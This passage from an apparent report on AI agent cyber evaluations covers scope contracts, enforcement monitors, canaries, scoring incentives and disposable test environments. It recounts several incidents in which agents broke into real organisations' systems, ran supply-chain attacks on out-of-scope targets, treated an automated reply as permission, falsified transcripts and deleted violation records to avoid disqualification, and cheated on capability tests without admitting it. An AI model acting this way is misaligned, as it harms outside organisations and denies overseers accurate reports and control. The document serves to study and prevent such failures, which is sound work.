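Raftari proposes a signed, machine-readable document that lists authorised targets, prohibited destinations, permitted classes of data, allowed actions and an expiry date. The contract designed by David and colleagues adds budgets and a disclosure policy that states which data may go to which destination. Neither covers everything an evaluation needs, so the table gives a fuller version for the earlier example of an agent that has to recover a secret from a practice server.

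| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Authorised targets | The practice server at one listed internal address, and no other system, even one with the same name. |
| Permitted data | Any file on the practice server, all of which are synthetic. |
| Permitted actions | Any attack on the practice server, and downloads from one listed software store. |
| Credentials | One user account created for this run, plus any credentials that the evaluators have planted on the practice server. |
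| Duration and budget | Four hours, one agent and 10,000 network requests. |
| Third parties | The agent must not enter, change or overload any outside system, or contact any outside person. |
| Other runs | The agent must not leave anything that another run could read, or use anything that another run has left. |
| Scorer | The agent must not read or change the scoring program, its records or the stored answer. |
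| Monitoring | The agent must not change, disable or evade the logs, the alerts or the stop mechanism. |
| Expiry | The permission lapses after 14 days, or at once if the model version or the environment changes. |

The duration limits how long a single run can last. No new run may start after the expiry date, so nobody can reuse an old approval for a newer model. David and colleagues leave time windows out of their formal core but accept that these windows matter in practice.

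The entry on other runs is based on AISI's experience. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* describes an agent that left public messages inviting other agents to work on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Other agents later found the messages and followed them. A specification that treats each run as separate would miss this outcome, because each run can stay within its own time limit and budget.

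David and colleagues turn their contract into a test that a program can apply. Before each event, such as a network request, a monitor checks five conditions: the target is in scope, the contract allows this kind of effect, no clause forbids it, the budget is not exhausted, and any declared disclosure goes to an authorised destination. A run with events *e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>n</sub>* satisfies the contract *C* if

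> Adm(*e<sub>k</sub>*, *e*<sub>1</sub>…*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, *C*) is true for every *k* from 1 to *n*,

where Adm stands for "admissible". The earlier events matter because of the budget: the contract admits request number 10,000 and refuses the next one. It also follows that every violation has an identifiable first event, which a reviewer can find in the record.

This test monitors only network connections, file operations and program starts, not the content of permitted messages, so it covers only some of the outcomes that a full list would include. A monitor like this cannot enforce "do not deceive a real person", but it can enforce "send nothing to an outside address", a broader rule that prevents the same harm. The formal guarantee also requires every event to pass through the monitor, and it does not protect against mistakes in the contract.

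### Outcomes nobody foresaw

However carefully evaluators write the two lists, some outcomes will be on neither. Raftari's formal rule refuses these, because it permits an action only if the action and the resource it uses are both on approved lists, the estimated risk is below a threshold and the authorisation is still valid. But a refusal leaves the agent stuck, and Lu argues that a stuck agent plans again and tries something else. The harness should therefore pause the run and refer the decision to a person.

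The argument for pausing is that an unnecessary pause costs far less than the harm a pause could prevent. Suppose an unlisted outcome has probability *q* of harming an outsider, the harm would cost *H*, and a pause that prevents it costs *c*. Pausing is then cheaper on average whenever *qH* > *c*. If a pause costs £100 of a reviewer's time and the harm would cost £100,000 (both invented figures), pausing is worthwhile once *q* exceeds 0.1 per cent. Few evaluators could justifiably claim that an outcome they never considered has a lower probability of causing harm than that.

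Official advice on agents in ordinary use has a similar emphasis. According to the AI company TinyFish, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand told organisations in May 2026 to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

Raftari lists three events that should force a review: repeated failure, the discovery of real-world infrastructure, and doubt about whether a target is simulated. The harness should also let the agent report that it is blocked, abstain, request a review or end the run. *ATOBench* instead forbids agents from asking for clarification during benchmark runs. This makes results easier to compare, but an agent unsure of its scope has to guess.

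Too many pauses are also a problem, because reviewers who see a constant stream of harmless requests tend to approve them without much thought. *CONTRA* treats confirmation as necessary only when the scope, reversibility or risk of an action clearly exceeds what the task implied. Evaluators can reduce pauses by listing routine outcomes as allowed and sorting the remaining cases automatically. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates the probability that each newly discovered system falls within the written scope. In one illustration, an ambiguous address scores 0.55 and the decision goes to a person. The example does not measure how well such a classifier works.

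Evaluators also need a result other than failure for an agent that pauses. In *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, "completed", "incomplete" and "stopped" can all be safe results. "Stopped" means that the agent ended harmlessly when there was no safe way to finish. The designers decide before the test whether a task is feasible with the authority and resources provided, so a task doesn't count as impossible just because a weak agent fails it. How evaluators score a pause also matters for enforcement, because it affects whether agents will choose to pause.

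### Four tests of a good entry

A forbidden outcome is of little use if nobody can tell whether it has occurred. "The agent must not behave recklessly" is too vague to check, unlike "the files in this folder must stay unchanged". *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses checkable conditions and compares file fingerprints, folder permissions and settings with their expected values. In one task, the agent has to clear the YouTube entries from a browsing history, and the benchmark checks that the other entries are still there.

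The check should also be much easier than the task, or the evaluators would need a second agent as capable as the first to supervise it. *ScopeBench* does this by placing an unpredictable code behind each forbidden boundary. If a simple comparison finds the code in the agent's answer, that proves the agent crossed the boundary. The US guidance recommends a related method, which The Vanguard USA describes as placing "canaries" in environments to reveal agents that gain access beyond their intended bounds. These checks miss agents that cross a boundary without bringing anything back. In *ScopeBench*, an automated judge that read the full records flagged 331 violations that the comparison missed.

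Evaluators must be able to attribute an outcome to a particular run. If fifty runs share an administrator account, evaluators can learn little from the log except that someone used the account. Raftari recommends giving each run separate credentials that have narrow permissions and expire quickly. An outcome that needs two runs, such as one agent following another's instructions, should count against both, because evaluators looking for a single responsible run might find none.

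Finally, the entry should include a rank for how easily somebody could undo the outcome. Evaluators can use the rank to decide which outcomes they must block beforehand and which they can detect and repair afterwards. Damage inside a throwaway copy disappears when the evaluators destroy the copy. A changed record in an outside company's system may be repairable, but only with that company's help. Nobody can recall a message that a person has read, or data that a stranger has downloaded. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports a case from ordinary business use in May 2026, in which an agent at the software company PocketOS deleted an entire production database and its backups. The chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. The loss would have been repairable with the backups, so deleting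 them made it far more serious.

### Hard cases

An agent might find a working password for a real company in a public code repository. Raftari notes that the availability of a credential does not give anyone authority to use it. The specification can allow the agent to report the discovery and forbid it from logging in. To test whether the agent would recognise and use a leaked password, evaluators can plant a synthetic one in the practice environment.

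A fictional target may have the same name as a real company, as happened in tests of both Gemini and an Anthropic model. The agent can't reliably tell the two apart, since its instructions name the company and the company exists. Google said that Gemini believed the websites were in scope. Evaluators should define targets by addresses they control and search for matching names before the run. They should also list any contradiction between the instructions and the environment as a reason to pause. Some agents notice such contradictions unaided. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes an Anthropic model that stopped after finding that it had access to the open internet, contrary to its prompt.

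Messages to outside people are harder to judge because many look harmless, such as a question on a technical forum or a correction sent to a software project. But the recipients have not agreed to take part in a test, and the evaluators can't undo the contact. TechRadar cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 and that went undetected for 72 days. The simplest rule is to forbid every message to anyone outside a named list, including public posts and web forms. An agent that discovers a real danger can tell the evaluators, who can warn the people affected.

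The specification should separate invalid results from unsafe ones. If the agent finds an answer key on a public page it is allowed to read, nobody is harmed, but the score is meaningless and the evaluators should discard the result. If the agent takes the key from behind another organisation's login, as in the Hugging Face case, that is a forbidden outcome whether or not it improves the score. Without this distinction, evaluators may treat a break-in as mere cheating and respond only by deleting the score.

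### Control incidents and near-misses

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA gives evaluators two terms for classifying what goes wrong, "control incident" and "near-miss". A significant uninstructed action is a control incident if it compromises limits that define the task's intended scope or ensure human oversight. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, a near-miss presents a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident. If an agent finds a stranger's password and reports it, that is neither. Logging in with the password would be a control incident, and a failed login would be at least a near-miss.

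The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computer systems. Unauthorised use of physical machinery, one of the guidance's examples, can be a control incident without being a cybersecurity incident.

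Implicit limits count too, so evaluators can't avoid the label just because nobody wrote a rule down. But people can disagree about what an implicit limit was, and Anthropic's comment on the AISI test shows how such a dispute might begin. Evaluators can settle most of these questions in advance with a written specification. Under the guidance, operators should also define each agent's security boundary and scope of action.

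The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, so it excludes those caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It also excludes the actions of a model with an intentional backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that somebody built in. According to the National Law Review, the purpose is to determine whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This distinction is useful to developers because an agent deceived by an attacker needs a different remedy from one that exceeds its limits unprompted.

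The cause makes little immediate difference to the organisation whose systems the agent entered. The TechRadar column objects that the exclusion leaves a gap in the definition, and that the guidance is written for AI developers and not for the outsiders their agents affect. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises another objection, from an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, that investigators often do not know an agent's intent when an incident occurs and so can't yet tell whether anyone instructed it. Both authors work for companies that sell security products, but the difficulty is real, as the AISI case shows. An agent that follows a message left by another agent has received instructions, though not from its operator and not clearly from an adversary.

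Other guidance may close part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its general advice on incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, presumably including prompt injection, and the other would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

Evaluators do not need to wait for that update, because a specification can forbid an outcome whatever caused it. David and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a web page containing a hidden command to send its findings to a stranger's server. Their monitor blocks the request because the destination is out of scope, whether the agent was obeying the hidden command or acting unprompted. Investigators can decide afterwards whether the attempt meets the official definition.

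## Keeping the limits in force when breaking them would raise the score

Evaluators can write a precise specification and still give the agent a reason to ignore it, because many harnesses score only whether the agent reached the goal. If the easiest route to the goal is outside the limits, an agent that takes it gets full marks, and one that stays within the limits may score zero.

A model normally does not learn from the result of an evaluation, so the score is not a reward in the usual sense. The pressure to break limits comes from the instruction to succeed and from earlier training, in which reinforcement learning strengthened whatever behaviour scored well. Training can also teach a model to respect limits, and most runs stay within them. But evaluators can't tell in advance whether a new model will do so on a hard task.

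Evaluators can back up a written limit in four ways. An instruction states the limit in the agent's prompt. A penalty lowers the agent's score for each violation the evaluators detect. A voided score means a success counts for nothing if the evaluators find that the agent broke a rule to get it. Technical enforcement makes the forbidden action fail, whatever the agent intends.

### How far instructions go

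AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a test in which the instructions left a gap. AISI was comparing two simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not specify how the agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI had intended them to use it to download tools, and to attack only the simulated networks. AISI had not previously realized that models with alignment training needed an explicit rule about this.

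In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The breakdown by model follows from the figures that AISI published:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate was 8 per cent, but it varied widely between models. Even the rate for Mythos 5 is a poor predictor for other tests, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting on the real world. It found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

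In AISI's next published test, a clearer instruction did not always keep the agent within its limits. AISI reported in September 2026 that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the cyber classifiers again off, in a full simulation so that no live system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install, on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. When AISI changed the prompt to explicitly limit the agent to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

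According to second-hand figures from the software vendor MindStudio, which seem to describe the same change, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs before the rules became more explicit and in 2 of 500 afterwards. The starting rate of 12 per cent doesn't match AISI's 29.2 per cent, so the two figures probably measure different things. If MindStudio's figures are right, a few sentences of clearer wording made violations about thirty times rarer. But a rate of 0.4 per cent still gives roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs, which is far too high for a safety case that relies on the instruction alone.

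AISI's main caveat is that signs of the simulation may have changed Astra's behaviour. The rate on real systems could therefore be higher or lower, though AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

OpenAI's own testing gave the opposite ranking. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models leave their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol left its scope in 48.2 per cent of cases and Astra in 0.0 per cent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted the less favourable independent findings, although the system card described them. Six days after publishing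 the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Both sets of results can be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. Evaluators therefore can't use a low violation rate on one test as evidence of a low rate on another, even for the same model.

### When breaking a limit pays

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large an incentive a penalty or a voided score would have to offset. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of success within the limits and a 90 per cent chance if it breaks them, and it values a success at *V*. If the agent is instructed to stay within the limits but faces no penalty or voided score for breaking them, staying within them is worth 0.05*V* on average and breaking them is worth 0.9*V*, or 18 times as much.

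Now suppose the evaluators void the score whenever they detect a violation, which happens with probability *d*. A crossing then pays only if nobody detects it, so it is worth 0.9(1 − *d*)*V*. Staying within the limits is better only if

> 0.9(1 − *d*) < 0.05, which means *d* > 1 − 0.05/0.9 ≈ 0.944.

The evaluators would have to detect more than about 94 per cent of violations to make crossing the limits worth less than staying within them. At 90 per cent, which would be a high rate for most monitoring, crossing is still worth 0.09*V*, nearly twice as much as staying within the limits.

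A penalty *L* for each detected violation works differently, because the agent can lose more than it hoped to gain. If it keeps its score but pays the penalty, a crossing is worth 0.9*V* − *dL*. With 50 per cent detection, staying within the limits is better only if

> 0.9*V* − 0.5*L* < 0.05*V*, which means *L* > 1.7*V*.

With 10 per cent detection, the penalty *L* would have to exceed 8.5*V*. If evaluators both void the score and impose a penalty, *L* has to exceed only 0.8*V* with 50 per cent detection.

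An enormous penalty can deter honest attempts if the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest attempts and the penalty is 10*V*. An honest attempt that would otherwise be worth 0.05*V* on average is then worth 0.05*V* − 0.1*V* = −0.05*V*. The agent would do best not to try at all, and the evaluators would learn nothing about its capability.

The required detection rate and penalty depend heavily on how likely the agent is to succeed within the limits. The next table varies that likelihood while keeping the chance of success at 90 per cent when the agent breaks the limits.

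| Chance of success within the limits | Detection needed if violations void the score | Penalty needed at 50% detection, if the agent keeps its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.8*V* |
| 5% | 94% | 1.7*V* |
| 25% | 72% | 1.3*V* |
| 50% | 44% | 0.8*V* |
| 80% | 11% | 0.2*V* |

When a task is impossible within the limits, voiding the score for breaking them gives the agent no reason to comply. The agent scores nothing whether it complies or is caught, so it does better by breaking the limits unless detection is perfect, in which case it is indifferent.

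The example describes an incentive and doesn't predict behaviour. Agents don't necessarily weigh expected values, and a model can only respond to a penalty it has learned about from its training or its prompt. The example also treats the detection rate as fixed, which makes the evaluators' position look stronger than it is, because an agent can try to lower that rate.

### Agents that expect disqualification

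METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 incident. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate. Within hours they had a general way to produce the answers to their tasks. They did not use it because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any answer obtained by an unintended method.

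Faced with the prospect of a voided score, these agents looked for ways to make a forbidden result look legitimate and to alter the record of what they had done, instead of returning to honest work. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of them took part. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

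This was one incident among agents that shared ideas, so it doesn't provide 1,200 independent observations. METR's team also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes them as often unreliable. The incident does show that voiding scores for violations can make matters worse if agents believe the penalty will be applied and are able to hide their violations.

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025), which collected examples of agent misbehaviour from the public, includes an earlier and much simpler case. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 model had to solve a puzzle by hand, under a rule against programming. It wrote a program anyway, and the game detected this and invalidated the puzzle. The agent then tried to delete the file that recorded the violation. The example is one of nine winners from 295 submissions, and contestants could refine their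 prompts until something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents behave this way.

Evaluators can't expect agents to report their own violations either. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A claim to detect 94 per cent of violations would therefore need evidence from records that the agent can't alter, checked against violations that the evaluators planted.

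### How violations distort a capability score

Evaluators who detect a violation must still decide how to count it, and that choice can largely determine the result. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when measuring the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

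METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more of this from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Most such cheating harms nobody outside the test, but it makes the score hard to interpret. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
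|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting the attempts as failures probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks if the shortcut had not been there. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

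METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. For a safety decision, the difference between 11 hours and 270 hours could easily matter more than any improvement in the tasks. Evaluators should at least publish the results under each method, along with the rate of violations.

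Evaluators would do even better to close the shortcut and let the run continue. The agent then has to attempt the task or give up, and either result is usable, although the agent may still waste its remaining time looking for another shortcut. Evaluators therefore have a reason to enforce limits even where no outsider is at risk.

Scoring rules can stop a detected violation from inflating a result, and in training they can teach a model that violations don't increase its reward. They can't protect people outside the test, because evaluators apply them after the agent has acted. Voiding a score does not undo a break-in, and the size of a penalty is unrelated to the damage to the victim. Preventing a forbidden outcome requires a safeguard that takes effect before the agent acts and works even on agents that aren't trying to score well.

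### A rule that ignores the value of success

Raftari's rule for refusing unlisted outcomes works in this way. Before each proposed action *a*, a program outside the agent's control calculates

> Allow(*a*) = **1**[*a* ∈ *A*<sub>scope</sub>] × **1**[resource(*a*) ∈ *W*] × **1**[risk(*a*) < *τ*] × **1**[*q<sub>t</sub>* = valid].

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The conditions are, in order, that the action is on the permitted list, the resource is on the allowlist *W*, the estimated risk is within the threshold *τ*, and the authorisation *q<sub>t</sub>* is valid. The formula multiplies the brackets, so a single 0 blocks the action.

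The practice-server example from the specification shows why all four conditions are necessary. Each blocked action below fails only one of them.

| Proposed action | Action | Resource | Risk | Authorisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to the practice server | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Allowed |
| Log in to a real company's server with the same name | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Blocked |
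| Upload a file to the listed software store | **Fail** | Pass | Pass | Pass | Blocked |
| Run an attack that could crash the machine hosting the practice server | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Blocked |
| Log in to the practice server after the permission has expired | Pass | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Blocked |

In the second row, the program wrongly rates a login to a real company as low-risk, perhaps because the task describes the company as fictional. The resource check still blocks the login.

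The formula does not include the value of success. Under a penalty, an agent may still break a limit if it expects to gain more than it loses. A constraint makes any attempt to break the limit fail, whether breaking it would raise the chance of success to 10 per cent or to 100 per cent.

Raftari wants this check to be separate from the network isolation, so that if one fails, the other remains in place. In the Anthropic and Google cases, agents had a live connection that the evaluators did not know about, but a separate check with a correct allowlist would still have refused the logins.

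The rule's risk condition is a weak point because it depends on an estimate, while evaluators can settle three other conditions by looking something up. The rule also judges one action at a time, but Raftari attributes the OpenAI incident to a combination of capabilities that might each have looked acceptable separately. Like the contract monitor of David and colleagues, the rule doesn't protect against actions that bypass it or mistakes in the lists.

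AISI's later testing shows why evaluators need to check that limits are actually enforced. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran its hardest simulated network with the internet off, but a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. No outsider was affected, but the test no longer measured how the models would gain that access. A capability test with tight limits can still be informative, and this one did distinguish between the models: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

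Raftari predicts that agents will take fewer unauthorised external actions when their scope is enforced than when it is only set out in written instructions, after allowing for differences in task completion. This allowance is needed because an enforcement program that blocked everything would prevent all violations but also stop the agent from completing any task. Nobody has tested the prediction. Raftari says that evidence of agents routinely bypassing the enforced scope would count against this part of the framework.

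### Impossible tasks and safe exits

Besides enforcing limits, evaluators can reduce the pressure on agents to break them. Evaluators often create this pressure by accident when they set a task that has no permitted solution. METR found that in the July incident, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. ExploitGym's developers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is not always easy to tell whether anyone can exploit a software flaw. Earlier, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents had also probed their boundaries after being blocked on a task.

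AISI found something similar in its own evaluation. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended scope. AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. It adds that this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed.

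A solvability check confirms before the run that the intended route works. AISI is adding such checks, and Raftari lists them among Anthropic's changes after its own incidents. The check is most convincing when a person or script completes the task in the final environment, with the same prompt, tools, credentials and limits as the agent. Checking only the practice network would not have been enough in AISI's case, because the fault was in the prompt.

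Evaluators of the strongest models can't check every task this way, because nobody has solved some of the most informative tasks. A cautious policy is to treat a task with no known solution as impossible when planning for safety. In the stylised example, that means assuming a voided score will not deter the agent and relying on enforcement instead.

Such a task also needs a safe exit, an action that lets the agent report that it is blocked and stop without failing. Raftari argues that persistence should depend on progress, permission and risk rather than count as a virtue in itself.

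A safe exit is harder to score than to provide. Suppose that, in the earlier example, voiding scores and detecting 80 per cent of crossings make a crossing worth 0.18*V*. If evaluators award 0.2*V* for an honest report of being blocked, an agent scores better by exiting than by crossing. But exiting is also better than an honest attempt for any agent whose chance of succeeding honestly is below 20 per cent. Such agents would leave at once, and the evaluators would miss the rare successes that a capability test is often meant to find.

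Evaluators could avoid this by recording exits separately and leaving them out of the capability score. They could also offer the exit only after repeated failure, so that the agent has to make a serious attempt first. Raftari predicts that a delayed exit will reduce boundary-probing on unsolved tasks without a practically significant loss on solvable ones. This prediction is also untested, and it is more doubtful than the one about enforced scope because an agent may give up on a task that it would have solved on the next attempt. The proposed experiment would vary whether tasks are solvable and include some in which the right response is to abstain immediately. Evaluators would have to decide beforehand how many lost successes they could accept.

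An exit that lets the agent ask for permission also depends on who answers. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A harness should therefore refuse every such request until a named person has reviewed it, and keep the action blocked until that person has changed the authorisation.

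## Testing against disposable copies of real systems

Rules and enforcement limit what an agent may do, but a capability evaluation still has to give it something to attack. A disposable copy of a real system can serve as the target, because an agent can wreck it without harming anyone. That protection doesn't extend beyond the copy, and in 2026 several agents went outside the copy during exercises that their prompts described as simulations.

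### The Anthropic incidents

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own evaluation records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, models had entered the systems of three real organisations.

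The runs used practice environments from the testing company Irregular. Each agent did a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also set no limit on where the agent could look. The models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training.

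In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had relied on AI agents to search the records and had missed a set of transcripts, which staff identified in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

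| Model | Runs | Why the agent looked elsewhere | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable, and its attempts to abort the task failed. | A third party's systems, including one person's personal information | The agent used up its token budget. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It could not find the answer on the intended target. | The user database of a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent lost access. |
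| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise named a software package that did not yet exist on the public index. | 15 outside systems that ran the agent's malicious package, and one security company's database | The session timed out. |
| Internal research model | 1 | The environment had shut down the target machine after 24 hours. | One company's systems | The agent recognised a real company and stopped. |

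In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 runs did the most serious damage. The agents obtained credentials and several hundred rows of live data, and in one run the agent deleted a user's account. The Mythos 5 package was online for less than an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so the number overstates the harm. But a scanner at one of those companies leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into a live database.

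In July, Anthropic treated the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might behave better. It later replayed the run from that moment, letting the model take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. If each set of ten actions were independent, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be about 43 per cent. If the model's decisions are strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

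Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they met was simulated. For the September analysis, it gave each result from the original run, on its own, to a separate instance of Mythos 5. These instances classified 79 per cent of the results as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1 per cent as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the model could recognise the evidence that the systems were real but interpreted it in whatever way let the task continue, and that it was reckless as well as mistaken.

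Neither of the two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed the intrusion. The office of US Representative Casar objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but its 5 November report on Anthropic is about the company's use of AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The findings above are therefore Anthropic's own, and AI graders produced many of the percentages.

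### The Google and Meta cases

Gemini's three intrusions during Irregular's May test followed the same pattern, but they are much less well documented. Raftari found only statements to Reuters and The Guardian, but no technical report from Google. A Google vice-president confirmed the intrusions and said that Gemini had stopped in all three. It stopped only after gaining access, so its stopping does not show that it would have respected a boundary. Google reportedly did not disclose the intrusions publicly at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. The model version, the logs and the data involved are not public.

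Raftari warns against assuming that the Google and Anthropic cases had the same technical cause. The two cases are not fully independent evidence either, because one company supplied the environments for both. Raftari's comparison leaves out Meta, the fourth company in TechRadar's count, so it doesn't show whether Meta's model went wrong in a similar way.

### Building a twin

Evaluators first decide which features of the real system the copy must reproduce, which depends on the capability they want to measure. If they want to know whether an agent can break into a hospital's records system, the software versions, network layout and defences should match the real ones, but the patients can be invented. *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, calls for an environment that resembles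 production closely enough to give valid findings and is separate enough that an attack can't reach anything real. AWS wrote this for companies that test their own agents, but both requirements apply equally to a copied system that an agent is asked to attack. The guidance also recommends mock versions of outside services wherever a full connection isn't necessary.

It is safer to start with an empty machine and add only the synthetic content the test needs than to copy the real system and delete whatever is sensitive. Evaluators who copy the real system have to find every password in every old configuration file, and missing one can give an agent access to something real. Every account, email address and key in the twin should be new and give no access to anything outside it.

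The evaluators then check whether the names and addresses in the exercise exist in the outside world or could be registered there. The check has to cover packages, web domains and online accounts as well as companies with the same or a similar name. An unused name can be as dangerous as one already in use. In the Mythos 5 incident, nobody owned the package name in the exercise document, so the agent was able to register it on the real index. Evaluators can register the names themselves, or use endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them. Reserved endings are safer, but an agent can easily recognise them as a sign of an exercise.

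Evaluators then place canaries, markers that reveal access beyond the boundary, outside the agent's scope but inside the outer containment, where they can give warning before an agent reaches someone else's system. A canary could be a file containing a unique code, or a password that opens nothing but raises an alert when someone tries it. Evaluators should test each canary by setting it off before the run, because if one is broken, an agent that leaves its scope can appear to have stayed within it.

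The number of canaries matters too. Suppose an agent strays into a folder of 1,000 files and opens 50 at random. If 10 of the files are canaries, the chance that it opens at least one of them is about 40 per cent, and with 50 canaries it is about 93 per cent. Real agents don't choose at random, so a few canaries in the most tempting places may detect straying better than many scattered ones. An untouched canary is only weak evidence that the agent stayed within its limits.

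The last step before a run is to confirm that no live route leads out of the twin. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation. The model under test should first examine the configuration for weaknesses and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It is instructed to stop and report if it gets out. Evaluators should check the routes from every machine in the twin, including the targets, because the research model's own workstation had no direct internet connection, but the model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack.

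### Starting fresh and destroying the twin

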